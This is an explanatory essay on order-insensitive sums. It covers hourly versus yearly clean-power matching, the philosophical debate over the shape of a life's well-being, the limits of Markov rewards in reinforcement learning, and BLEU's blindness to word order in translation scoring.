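where gₜ is the clean generation in hour t for which the buyer holds certificates, dₜ is the buyer's consumption in that hour, and the sums run over all 8,760 hours of the year. Moving generation from one hour to another leaves the left side unchanged. If the boundaries of the certificate market are loose, the sums also run over regions. A buyer in a region that burns coal can then use certificates from a sunny region, even if no power line connects the two.

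### A year with two hours

Suppose the year has only two hours, one during the day and one at night, and a data centre uses 100 MWh in each. Its owner buys the certificates of a new solar farm that generates 200 MWh during the day and nothing at night. A gas plant supplies the data centre at night and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh, roughly the figure for gas power that Ricks, Xu and Jenkins give in *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States* (2022). The gas plant emits 40 tonnes, but the owner reports zero because the certificates cover the year's total use. The owner would also report zero with a wind farm that generated 100 MWh in each hour, but then the data centre would need no gas.

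The net effect on CO₂ depends on what the spare solar power replaces. By day the farm sends 100 MWh to other customers. If they would otherwise have used gas, the spare power avoids 40 tonnes of CO₂, which cancels out the night's emissions. The reported zero is then correct for the overall effect, although the data centre still ran on gas at night. If the other customers already had enough solar power, the spare 100 MWh avoids no emissions and the night's 40 tonnes remain.

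The solar farm may also take the place of one that another developer would have built anyway. The grid then has the same plants and emissions as if the owner had bought no certificates. The result of yearly matching is the same in all these cases.

### How the rule shapes the purchase

There are two main proposals for making the rule depend on the hour. Hourly matching counts clean generation only up to the buyer's consumption in the same hour, which gives the score

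Σₜ min(gₜ, dₜ) / Σₜ dₜ

The data centre with the solar farm scores (100 + 0)/200 = 50%. The other proposal, often called emissions matching, weights each hour by the emissions that a change in demand would cause:

Σₜ (dₜ − gₜ) × eₜ ≤ 0

Here eₜ is the short-run marginal emissions rate, which is how much the grid's emissions rise if someone uses one more MWh in hour t and the set of power plants stays the same.

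A buyer who wants to meet a rule at the lowest cost will buy clean power in the cheapest hours the rule allows. Suppose clean power costs $2 per MWh more than ordinary power by day, when solar is plentiful, and $40 more at night. Suppose also that each additional MWh of demand causes 0.2 tonnes of emissions by day and 0.4 at night, so the data centre's consumption counts as 60 tonnes.

| Rule | Cheapest purchase by day | Cheapest purchase at night | Extra cost per MWh used |
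|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly matching | 200 MWh | 0 | $2 |
| Emissions matching | 300 MWh | 0 | $3 |
| Hourly matching at 100% | 100 MWh | 100 MWh | $21 |

Under emissions matching, the buyer purchases more solar power but no power at night. Night power avoids twice the emissions per MWh but costs twenty times as much. In this example, the buyer would switch to night power only if a MWh of solar avoided less than 0.02 tonnes of emissions.

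### Evidence from power-system models

Nobody can observe what the grid would have looked like without a particular purchase, so researchers simulate it. Ricks and colleagues did this for hydrogen. An electrolyser, which makes hydrogen by splitting water, needs about 50 kWh of electricity per kilogram. If that electricity comes from gas plants, each kilogram of hydrogen causes about 20 kg of CO₂, twice as much as the usual method of making it from natural gas. These emissions mattered because the United States had just introduced a tax credit of up to $3 per kilogram for clean hydrogen.

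They used a model of the western US grid in 2030 that finds the cheapest combination of plants to build, retire and run. They added a large electrolyser to one region at a time and compared total emissions with those of the same grid without it. When producers had no obligation to buy clean power, each kilogram of hydrogen caused more than 10 kg of CO₂ emissions in every region and nearly 40 kg in Wyoming and Colorado. Emissions exceeded 10 kg even in the Pacific Northwest, where hydropower keeps average emissions low, because much of the additional electricity came from fossil plants that would otherwise have run less or closed.

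According to the summary in *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025), yearly matching consistently left hydrogen with higher emissions than the usual method. Hourly matching with new, local generators brought emissions close to zero where competition for wind and solar sites was low. Ricks and colleagues found that hourly matching added less than $1 per kilogram to the cost, compared with no requirement. They also found that it could not remove all indirect emissions, since subsidised hydrogen producers take some of the best clean resources from other users.

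In *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues applied the same model to ordinary companies. In their main scenarios, 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand in California, or in Wyoming and Colorado, took part in voluntary purchasing. Under every rule, buyers had to use new plants in their own region.

Buyers who matched by the year bought almost only solar power in California and almost only wind power in Wyoming and Colorado. Other developers then built less of the same technology. New solar farms all produce at about the same time, which lowers the price of electricity in those hours and makes the next solar farm less profitable. The purchases displaced little or no fossil generation, so in the long run they reduced emissions little or not at all. Emissions matching had almost the same result. Even at midday, fossil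 plants often met small changes in demand, so solar power earned nearly full credit for avoiding emissions, although in the long run it mostly replaced other solar power.

Hourly matching cut emissions significantly. At lower targets, Californian buyers combined solar with batteries and a little wind and geothermal power. As the target approached 100%, they added technologies that otherwise went unbuilt in the model, such as long-duration storage and gas plants that capture their carbon. The extra cost was near zero for yearly and emissions matching but could exceed $20 per MWh for hourly matching. For a tenth of California's commercial and industrial demand, about 19 million MWh, a $20 premium would total roughly $380 million a year. A wider choice of advanced technologies reduced the premium.

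### Where hourly matching does less well

Some of these results depend on policy. When Xu and colleagues modeled a grid required to get 80% of its electricity from clean sources, yearly matching became the cheapest way for buyers to reduce emissions further, although the reductions were modest. Under a binding requirement, other developers cannot cut back as freely when a company buys clean power. *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, by the US electricity research institute EPRI, also reports that hourly matching can reduce emissions, but that the effect depends on policy incentives, the region and the available technologies.

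The effect of yearly matching on emissions also depends on how flexible demand is. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets* cites a finding by Zeyen and colleagues that hourly matching prevented hydrogen from raising emissions, but that monthly or yearly matching could also avoid large increases on some grids and with flexible electrolysers. A producer who can stop when electricity is expensive will often stop when wind and sun are scarce, even without an hourly rule, but a data centre that must run all night has less freedom to do so.

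Weather can make hourly matching more expensive than a model based on a single year suggests. Xu and colleagues used weather from 2012, but a portfolio that barely covers demand in one year may fall short during a long windless spell in another. NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* describes a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included several years of weather for this reason.

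Another objection concerns how developers finance their projects. Xu and colleagues assume that developers build whatever a well-functioning market would support, so a company's purchase easily replaces one that would have happened anyway. If lenders in practice insist on a long-term contract with a reliable buyer, more of the projects that companies sign up for may be additional. The consultancy E3 (2024) examined this question in a Meta-sponsored study of yearly and hourly matching in California.

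For a buyer with a fixed budget, the choice between yearly and hourly matching depends mainly on what share of the purchases is additional. At the prices in the example, the $4,200 that covers the data centre's 200 MWh hour by hour would buy 2,100 MWh of daytime solar power. If only a tenth of that solar power were additional and replaced gas, yearly matching would do slightly more good than hourly matching, even if all the hourly purchases were additional. But if almost none were additional, as Xu and colleagues found under the policies of the time, the low price would be no advantage.

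### What the repairs still ignore

The hourly score depends on the joint distribution of generation and consumption, because it is calculated from how much of each occurred in the same hour. But it does not account for how dirty the grid was in the hours when the buyer fell short. Suppose a data centre has constant demand, and clean generation covers 90 hours out of 100 and is zero in the other ten. The score is 90% whether those ten hours fall when the grid runs on coal or when it has plenty of spare hydropower. This problem disappears only at 100%, because then there are no hours of shortfall.

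Ricks and colleagues used a formula without this defect to assign emissions to hydrogen producers. It multiplies the shortfall in each hour by the grid's average emissions rate in that hour, and a surplus in one hour cannot cancel a shortfall in another. But average rates can understate emissions because the plants that respond to new demand may be much dirtier than the average, as in the Pacific Northwest.

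An hourly rule also does not require the generators to be new. A company could match every hour by signing a contract with an old hydropower dam and leave the grid as it was. Ricks, Xu and their colleagues allowed only new plants in the main cases of their studies, so their results do not support hourly matching on its own. Even if a plant is new, a developer may have already planned to build it.

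Regional deliverability requires that the clean power could plausibly reach the buyer. It prevents buyers in a coal region from counting solar power generated on a separate grid, but someone has to draw the regions, which brings back a form of the areal unit problem. In a large region, a congested power line may separate the solar farms from the buyers, and the regional total will not show it. The western US models assume that power moves freely within each region. Deliverability also excludes purchases in distant places with dirty grids, where supporters of emissions matching say the same money could avoid more CO₂.

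Emissions matching distinguishes a coal hour from a clean one, but only as well as its weights do. If the marginal rate is the same in every hour, eₜ cancels out of the formula, leaving the yearly total. This nearly happened for California in Xu and colleagues' simulations, where the rate varied little over an average day. Short-run rates are also calculated for a fixed set of power plants, so they exclude the effect of another developer deciding not to build a solar farm. Long-run rates would include that effect, but estimating them requires a model, so they depend on its assumptions about policy and finance.

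### The dispute over the accounting rules

In July 2025 the GHG Protocol's standards board approved a draft for public consultation. Large organisations would have to match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour and buy them from generators that could plausibly deliver the power. Smaller ones could continue to match by the year, and an organisation without hourly data could use a standard load profile, which is a typical pattern of use over the day. A standard profile leaves out some of the information that hourly matching needs, so if a factory moves its work from midnight to noon, its profile stays the same and its score does not improve.

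GHG Protocol (2026) reports that, of the 909 respondents who rated the draft's hourly matching proposal, 22% supported it and 70% gave it little or no support. Among companies, the figures were 12% and 82%. Academics and non-profit organisations split almost evenly, while 81% of data and software providers, who could expect new business, were in favour. Respondents were self-selected, and those who expected higher costs were less likely to support the change.

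Among supporters, 96% wanted to stop companies from using solar power to cover their consumption at night. Among opponents, 87% feared that the requirement would discourage companies from buying clean power voluntarily, and 86% objected to the administrative burden. Some opponents also questioned tracing electricity at all, since nobody can follow it through a shared grid from a generator to a buyer at any time of day. WattTime's *Experts warn GHG Protocol's Scope 2 accounting proposal focuses on accuracy* (2025) objects on different grounds, favouring a count of avoided emissions. Xu and colleagues report that by 2023 Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors had announced plans to pursue emissions matching, while Google and Microsoft had announced plans to match by the hour.

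The hour of generation matters to people in this dispute who want to know which emissions belong to a company's consumption. For those who mainly want companies to put money into clean power, it matters only if it affects what developers build. The minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) describe two corresponding theories. The "Three Pillars" theory is that companies finance useful new capacity if they have to buy power from new generators in the right hour and region. The "Market Expansion" theory is that yearly matching with broad boundaries draws more buyers and money into the market.

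In an informal poll in July 2026, a large majority of the board backed developing a separate metric for each theory. Separate metrics would make the disagreement visible, but they could let companies advertise whichever figure looks better. The board has not decided whether either metric will be compulsory. Avoided emissions would probably go into a separate statement, and GHG Protocol (2026) already advises companies not to subtract them from their other figures. The official timetable, announced on 29 July 2026, includes another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, in the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, the 2015 guidance remains in place.

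Some supporters of the draft cited hydrogen rules as a precedent. The European Union's 2023 rules let producers of renewable hydrogen match by the month until the end of 2029 and required hourly matching from 2030. The US Treasury's final rules of January 2025 for the hydrogen tax credit set the same date for hourly matching but allowed yearly matching until then. In July 2025 Congress restricted the credit to plants whose construction begins before 2028.

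### What data-centre operators do

Yearly matching is still the most common practice among large operators, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Of the four operators it compares, three had reached 100% yearly matching, in 2017, 2020 and 2023, and the fourth aimed to reach it by 2030.

Google has matched all its electricity use with clean electricity on a yearly basis since 2017, but its hourly score for 2024 was 66%. The hourly score also counts clean electricity in the ordinary grid supply, so the gap would be larger if it counted only the power that Google buys under contract. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts* (Riepin and Brown, 2024) uses a similar score in a model of Europe. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes the company's use of certificates that record the hour of generation.

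Holder reports in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (2026) that Amazon's emissions rose even though it matched its global energy use with clean power. The rise is weaker evidence against yearly matching than it may seem, because a company's total also includes emissions from sources such as transport and construction, which electricity certificates don't cover.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). This lets customers and investors see when a company's clean supply falls short, but it does not oblige the company to buy any clean power at night.

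## Sums of well-being and the order of events in a life

Yearly matching adds up a buyer's clean electricity without regard to the hour, and the additive view of well-being treats the good and bad times of a life in the same way. It starts from momentary well-being, which is how well things are going for a person at one time. The value of the whole life for that person is then the sum

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T

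where wₜ is well-being in period t and T is the number of periods. The sum is permutation-invariant over times, just as anonymity makes an inequality index permutation-invariant over people.

In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life has five twenty-year stages at well-being levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another has the same stages in reverse order. Both add up to 250, so the additive view ranks them as equal. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, the additive view would rank it higher. Many people think the improving life is better. Philosophers use the name "shape of a life hypothesis" for the idea that the order of good and bad times can matter in itself.

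One reason to use a plain sum, which ignores the order of events, is that it rules out favoring a good only because it comes sooner. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that the date of a good is not by itself a reason to care more or less about it. Someone who gives up a large pleasure next year for a small one today, only because today comes first, seems to be making a mistake.

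### Velleman's argument

In 1982, Michael Slote used an example of two politicians to challenge the idea that the value of a life is the sum of the well-being in it. One spends years out of power, then wins high office and does great good until he dies. The other wins the same office young and achieves as much, but then loses power and never regains it. Slote expected most people to call the first man more fortunate, and concluded that goods count for more when they come late in life.

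Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, shares Slote's judgement about the politicians but rejects the explanation. In Dorsey's reconstruction, Velleman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The additive view is true only if adding up momentary well-being gives the value of the life.
2. Relations between events at different times can affect the value of the life.
3. Those relations cannot affect momentary well-being.
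4. So the sum can miss part of a life's value, and the additive view is false.

Velleman supports the second premise with cases in which a later event changes what an earlier one meant. A politician's years of hard work might end in an election victory or in a lottery win that pays for early retirement. Even if both make him equally well off from then on, the victory makes the work a good investment, while the lottery win makes it unnecessary. People also think it important to learn from a misfortune. If only total well-being mattered, learning equally valuable lessons from an encyclopedia would do just as well.

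The third premise assumes that well-being at a given moment depends only on the facts of that moment. If a child grows up in misery and later achieves everything she hoped for, people may say that her adulthood made up for her childhood, but not that her childhood was less miserable than it seemed.

Velleman also objects that the additive view counts a happy childhood as a gain that no later disaster can erase. He observes that readers of a biography do not think after the early chapters that its subject is already fifteen years ahead. This case is less persuasive than the others, since many parents would say that nobody can take a happy childhood away.

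Velleman's argument works if it is reasonable to prefer a life that improves, even if not everyone does, because the additive view rules out that preference in advance. He also allows that a life with almost no story, such as one spent semiconscious from birth to death, might be worth just the sum of its moments.

#### The same well-being in the same order

If Slote is right, we can fix the sum just by giving well-being more weight the later it comes in life. Velleman doubts this. Suppose the politician knows nothing about his life except that it will contain ten successful years, either in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman expects him to be indifferent, because he can't tell from the date alone whether the success will complete a long rise or precede a decline.

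Velleman extends the argument by comparing two lives that each include ten troubled years of marriage. In one, those years lead to happiness as the marriage matures. In the other, they end in divorce and an immediate, happy remarriage, and the person regards the first marriage as a dead loss. Velleman stipulates that well-being is the same at every moment of both lives and still thinks that the first life may be better. If so, no formula that takes only w₁, …, w_T as its input can be right, however it treats their order. The additive view would then ignore both the order of good and bad times and the connections between the events behind them, and a new formula using the same inputs could correct only the first omission.

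### Slope or story

Joshua Glasgow proposed in 2013 that gains in well-being are good in themselves and losses bad in themselves. If they count in proportion to their size, with a weight λ, the value of a life is

V = Σwₜ + λ Σ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) = Σwₜ + λ(w_T − w₁)

because all the intermediate levels cancel out of the second sum. With λ at 0.5, Temkin's improving life scores 290 and its reverse 210. But a life at 10, 70, 30, 50 and 90 also scores 290, since it has the same total and the same first and last stages. To count the reversal in the middle, losses need more weight than gains. If they count twice as much, with weights of 1 and 0.5, that life drops to 270 and the steady climb stays at 290. Guy Fletcher defends a different repair, in which well-being at the end of a life counts for more than well-being at any other point.

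Dorsey objects that proposals of this kind also apply to short periods. On one weekend, he has a wonderful Friday evening watching football with a friend, drinks too much, and feels awful on Saturday and slightly better on Sunday. On another, he starts out hungover from Thursday and recovers in time for a wonderful Sunday. The second weekend improves and the first declines, but he sees little difference in value between them. He reacts the same way to two people whose lives are equally good and who get the same total pleasure from a weekly glass of wine, though the pleasure grows over the years for one and fades for the other. Glasgow accepts that the improving weekend is better. Such small differences are hard to judge, and these cases seem unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees.

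Dorsey thinks an upward slope is usually a sign of something else, such as a long project that succeeded. He compares John Riggins, a football star whose greatest moments came in his early thirties, with Jack McKeon, who won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. Both careers succeeded, and Dorsey sees no reason to favour McKeon's life just because its peak came later.

Hersch and Weltman (2025), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five happy ones. Accepting would flatten the person's upward slope, but refusing would be absurd. Glasgow's formula can explain why. Raising w₁ by 10 adds 10 to the sum and subtracts 10λ, so the life improves whenever λ is below 1. Glasgow himself suggests a limit of this sort, and Hersch and Weltman respond that total well-being then seems to explain everything. That response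 goes too far, because with λ at 0.5, more well-being at any one time always makes a life better, but the improving life at 250 is still better than the declining one at 252.

### Defences of the sum

Defenders of the additive view say that order matters only through its effects. Someone whose life has improved can enjoy remembering how far she has come, and someone with good prospects can enjoy looking forward to them. These pleasures occur at particular times, so the sum already includes them. Fred Feldman, a hedonist, argues that either people notice the direction of their lives and feel better or worse for it, in which case their totals differ, or they don't notice, in which case it is hard to see how the direction affects them. But a person might notice and still end up with the same total because other pleasures make up the difference, which is the case Velleman asks readers to imagine.

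Achievement may also affect the comparison without readers noticing. Babies can't write novels or run businesses, so a life that peaks in infancy sounds empty even if the example stipulates equal total well-being. Hersch and Weltman therefore use Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger. One version of Button lives forwards, with well-being of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the other lives the same stages in reverse. A listener who heard Button's story without knowing its direction could still judge much about how good his life was.

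Hersch and Weltman also suspect that people picture themselves partway through each life. Suppose one life has levels of 3, 2 and 1 and another has 1, 2 and 3. After the first period, the person in the declining life has 2 and 1 to come. If she could have the other life's remaining 2 and 3 instead, her total would rise from 6 to 8, so she has every reason to want that future even if she cares only about the total. People also tend to prefer their suffering to be behind them, and an improving life puts more of it in the past. This explains much of why improvement appeals to the person living the life. It explains less well why people judge the finished lives of strangers in the same way, although imagining a stranger's life may involve imagining living it.

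#### Counting the story within each moment

Dorsey argues that well-being can be summed over a life even if stories matter, and does so by denying Velleman's third premise. Suppose someone wanders into a theatre and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, the main award in American college football. Winning it is surely better, at that moment, for a player who has worked towards it for years. If relations to other events can change momentary well-being in this way, the importance of stories is compatible with the sum.

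Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, replies that this is not enough, because the additive view also requires that relations between events contribute to a life's value in no other way. Later events can redeem or spoil earlier ones, so how well off the player is on the night of the award would then depend on what happens years later. Brown finds this implausible, though Dorsey accepts that such effects can occur.

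Brown also asks whether the equal levels in the original example already include the value of the story. If they do, the additive view makes the two lives equally good, which is what the example was supposed to refute. If they don't, including it makes the totals unequal, and nothing remains to explain. A defender of the additive view can say that the lives are equal only before this value is included, much as an economist can adjust incomes for family size before applying an anonymous index. But anyone who adds up daily surveys of well-being will have the unadjusted figures. Dorsey's proposal may save the additive view as a theory, but such surveys would still miss whatever depends on later events.

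### What people choose

Economic models usually assume that people want good things sooner. If so, they should prefer a declining series of consumption to a rising one with the same total. Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Negative Time Preference* (1991), report that most people feel nearly the opposite and regard a deteriorating series as close to the worst pattern.

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that people's preferences about timing depend on how the options are presented. Among people who preferred a French restaurant to a Greek one, 80% wanted a French dinner in one month rather than in two. When they had to choose the order of a French and a Greek dinner, 57% put the French one second. People may discount a single outcome for delay and yet prefer improvement when they can see the whole sequence.

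Some preferences about sequences don't fit any set of weights on dates. Loewenstein asked people in 1987 whether they would rather have a French dinner this weekend or next. When they would be eating at home on the other weekends, 84% chose next weekend, but when they already had a lobster dinner planned for the weekend after next, just over half chose this weekend. The lobster dinner is the same in both options, so it would cancel out in a weighted sum. People seem to want to spread out their treats, so the value of one dinner depends on when the others take place.

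In a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. If the salary changes by $1,000 a year and savings earn 5% interest, someone on the falling salary could save some of the early pay, spend as much each year as the rising salary would have provided, and have about $890 left over in first-year dollars. The preference might still make sense for someone who doubts they would save, or who values the feeling of being promoted.

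These studies are good evidence against the standard model of choice, but only indirect evidence about the value of lives, because the respondents compared dinners and salaries rather than equal amounts of well-being. A person whose French dinner is two months away also has longer to look forward to it, and the additive view would count that pleasure too.

### When sensitivity to order is a mistake

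Research on pain shows how a preference about sequences can go wrong. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked people to hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the participants held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 participants chose the longer one.

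Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember. In an experiment with pleasant and unpleasant films, the average of viewers' strongest and final feelings predicted their overall ratings well, and the length of the film added little to the prediction. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern when they recorded moment-to-moment pain in 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up with shock waves. Patients' later judgements of total pain closely matched their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

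Suppose a procedure causes pain of 2, 8 and 7 in three successive minutes. The total is 17, and the average of the peak and the end is 7.5. A fourth minute at 3 raises the total to 20 but lowers the peak–end average to 5.5. Someone who relies on memory will prefer the longer procedure, even though it includes all the pain of the shorter one and adds more.

Choosing the longer procedure is a mistake if the person wants less pain and believes that the longer procedure provides it. A preference for improvement doesn't justify the choice either, unless it is very strong. In Glasgow's formula with λ at 0.5, the extra minute subtracts 3 from the sum and adds only 2 for the drop in pain from 7 to 3. A useful check is to show people the complete record, with its total, and ask again. Those who change their minds had misjudged the amount of pain, while those who don't may value the order, though their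 preference could still be a bias.

A gentler ending can still have real benefits. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned half of 682 patients to have the tip of the instrument left in place for a short, less painful extra interval at the end of the procedure. These patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9 on a ten-point scale. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy, after adjustment for other factors. The extra minutes only add to the total pain of the procedure, but a total of well-being over the patient's remaining life would also include years of milder memories and perhaps a cancer caught early.

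People also judge lives partly by their endings. Ed Diener and colleagues found in 2001 that people rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly higher than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. But few people who had lived a wonderful life would choose to die rather than have those years. A preference that appears when people rate a life as a story, but not when they choose how to live, is weak evidence about what is good for the person.

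### Discounting favours decline

The commonest way to make a sum over time depend on order is exponential discounting, which multiplies well-being in each successive period by another factor of γ:

V = w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …

If γ is below 1, early goods count for more. The table applies this and the other proposals to a life of three periods.

| Score | Improving life (1, 2, 3) | Declining life (3, 2, 1) |
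|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 5.23 | 5.61 |
| Weights that rise with time, γ = 1.1 | 6.83 | 6.41 |
| Sum plus half the overall gain | 7 | 5 |

Discounting breaks the tie in favour of the declining life. Whenever a worse period comes just before a better one, swapping them gives the better period the larger weight and raises the score, so the highest-scoring order for any set of levels is from highest to lowest. There are good reasons to discount, such as the chance that a person won't live to enjoy a later good, but they have nothing to do with the shape of a life.

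A discount factor γ above 1 ranks the improving life first, as Slote would. But the sum still gives each date a fixed weight, so it can't represent a preference for spreading out treats. Over an endless future, the sum may also grow without limit.

### Rewards that depend only on the present

Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the AI Economist's tax planner, usually scores behaviour with a sum of this kind. The sum, called the return, adds up the agent's rewards from every step. Without discounting, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give a return of 6 in any order.

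Designers usually also make the reward Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step (the agent's state, and perhaps its action and the next state). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviors, a ranking of behaviors, and a ranking of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions an agent can go through. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward where one exists and report when none does.

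A return can't express some rankings of trajectories. Suppose a student trains in music or law, graduates, and then works in an orchestra or a law firm. Suppose also that training someone uses is better than training they waste, so both matched careers rank above both mismatched ones. After graduation, the state no longer records the training, so the return is a number for the training plus a number for the job, whatever the discount factor. If these numbers are m for music training, l for law training, o for the orchestra job and f for the law firm job, the matched careers score m + o and l + f, and the mismatched ones score m + f and l + o. Both pairs add up to m + l + o + f, so the matched careers can't both score higher than the mismatched ones.

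This is close to Velleman's point about effort and reward. Discounting doesn't help because the value of the job depends on the training, while the reward for the job is the same for everyone who holds it.

The designer can fix this by adding the relevant history to the state. If the state at work includes the student's training, the designer can give a higher reward for a job that matches it. With the complete history in the state, a reward at the final step can express any ranking of finitely many trajectories. But with ten possible states and twenty steps there can be 10²⁰ histories, and an agent that treats each one separately can't apply what it learns from one to another. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a more compact form of memory called a reward machine, which tracks only the past events that affect the reward. In the example it would need to store only whether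 the student trained in music or law, but the designer has to know in advance that this matters.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must meet the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and putting the same first step before two possible futures must only rescale the difference in value between them, without reversing it. The student's preferences break this second condition, because training in music makes the orchestra the better future and training in law makes the firm better.

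Discounting can create a need for memory. Silviu Pitis (2023) proved from plausible axioms that a Markov reward cannot generally combine several objectives with different discount factors. If one objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and another 0.5, the weight of the first relative to the second is multiplied by 1.8 at every step, so the right trade-off depends on how much time has passed. Adding one parameter for each objective is enough to fix this.

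Other limits are harder to remove. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) showed that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in three broad classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve attitudes to risk. Rohan Subramani and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives in reinforcement learning and found none that was both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with the methods then available.

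## Word order in translation scores and image–caption models

People disagree about whether the order of good and bad years matters in itself, but word order clearly matters in most sentences. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words but describe different scenes. The formula for BLEU, for many years the standard score for machine translation, ignored many such differences. Some models that match images with captions also ignored them, in their case because of their training data.

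### How BLEU counts matches

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human judges. It compares a machine translation with one or more reference translations by people. For word sequences of each length from one to four, it takes the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in a reference. These shares are p₁ to p₄, and the score is their geometric mean times a brevity penalty:

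BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP is 1 unless the output is shorter than the references, in which case it is lower.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) examine a machine translation of a sentence about a prisoner on his way to Miami. The translation begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and has 18 words, counting punctuation marks. There are four reference translations.

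| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

One of the references also has 18 words, so there is no brevity penalty and the score is 0.42.

Ten of the sentence's 17 pairs of neighbouring words match. Cutting the sentence at the other seven gives eight phrases, such as "he was" and "to the American plane". Every matching sequence of two or more words lies inside a single phrase, because a sequence that crossed a cut would contain a pair that occurs in no reference. Reordering the phrases therefore destroys no matches. It also leaves the numbers of sequences in the table unchanged, so the score cannot fall.

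A sentence of k words with b matching pairs has k − 1 − b cuts, which leave k − b phrases and (k − b)! ways to arrange them. Here that gives 8! = 40,320 arrangements. One is "taken which will to Miami, Florida. when to the American plane he was, appeared calm", which also scores 0.42. Some score higher. For example, putting "which will" straight after "to the American plane" creates a new match, because one reference contains "plane which".

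BLEU normally pools the matches from a whole test set, so the numbers of arrangements for each sentence multiply. Two sentences like this one have 1.6 billion combined arrangements. Callison-Burch and colleagues also found single sentences with more than 10⁷³ arrangements in the output of the system that came second by BLEU in a 2005 evaluation. Such a sentence needs at least 55 phrases. The count falls quickly as translations improve. If 15 of the 17 pairs in the 18-word sentence had matched, it would have had only 3! = 6 arrangements.

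BLEU is not fully permutation-invariant. The single-word share p₁ ignores order, but shuffling individual words usually breaks up the pairs of adjacent words that match the reference, and a sentence with no matching pairs scores 0. A translation score should still allow some freedom to move phrases. "On Monday the minister resigned" and "the minister resigned on Monday" are equally good translations, so it would be unfair to penalize either one. Callison-Burch and colleagues accept this aim but argue that BLEU allows far more variation than any reader would.

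### The 2005 evaluation

In 2005, NIST, the US standards institute, scored Arabic–English translation systems with BLEU and asked people to rate how fluent each translation was and how much of the meaning it kept. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

English speakers produced the winning entry by choosing among automatic translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries in the comparison were fully automatic and similar to one another. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU explained 87% of the variation in the ratings for meaning among those six, but only 14% when they included the winner. They also ran their own test on French, where BLEU greatly underestimated a rule-based system compared with statistical ones. BLEU seems to have been a fair guide to progress among similar systems but a poor way to compare different kinds.

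Neither result isolates the effect of word order. In one sentence about an Iranian minister skipping a conference, the winning entry has "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott", and BLEU gives no credit for a paraphrase that appears in no reference. The count of arrangements proves that BLEU can miss bad word order, but the 2005 ranking may have more to do with how BLEU treats synonyms.

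### The scores that replaced it

Newer metrics compare meanings as well as words. BERTScore represents each word by a vector that depends on the words around it, so moving a phrase can change the score. BLEURT and COMET use language models trained on human ratings of translations. In 2022 the organisers of the metrics competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, included "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their report, which *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) cites.

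*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests what such metrics respond to by making 35 kinds of controlled change to English translations from ten languages. One change shuffles all the words, and another swaps words. A metric passes if it scores the altered translation lower than the original. Across 14 metrics and about 31,000 examples, the learned metrics did far better than those that count matching strings. But one learned metric, a version of COMET that uses no reference translation, was more sensitive to a repeated word than to a completely unrelated translation.

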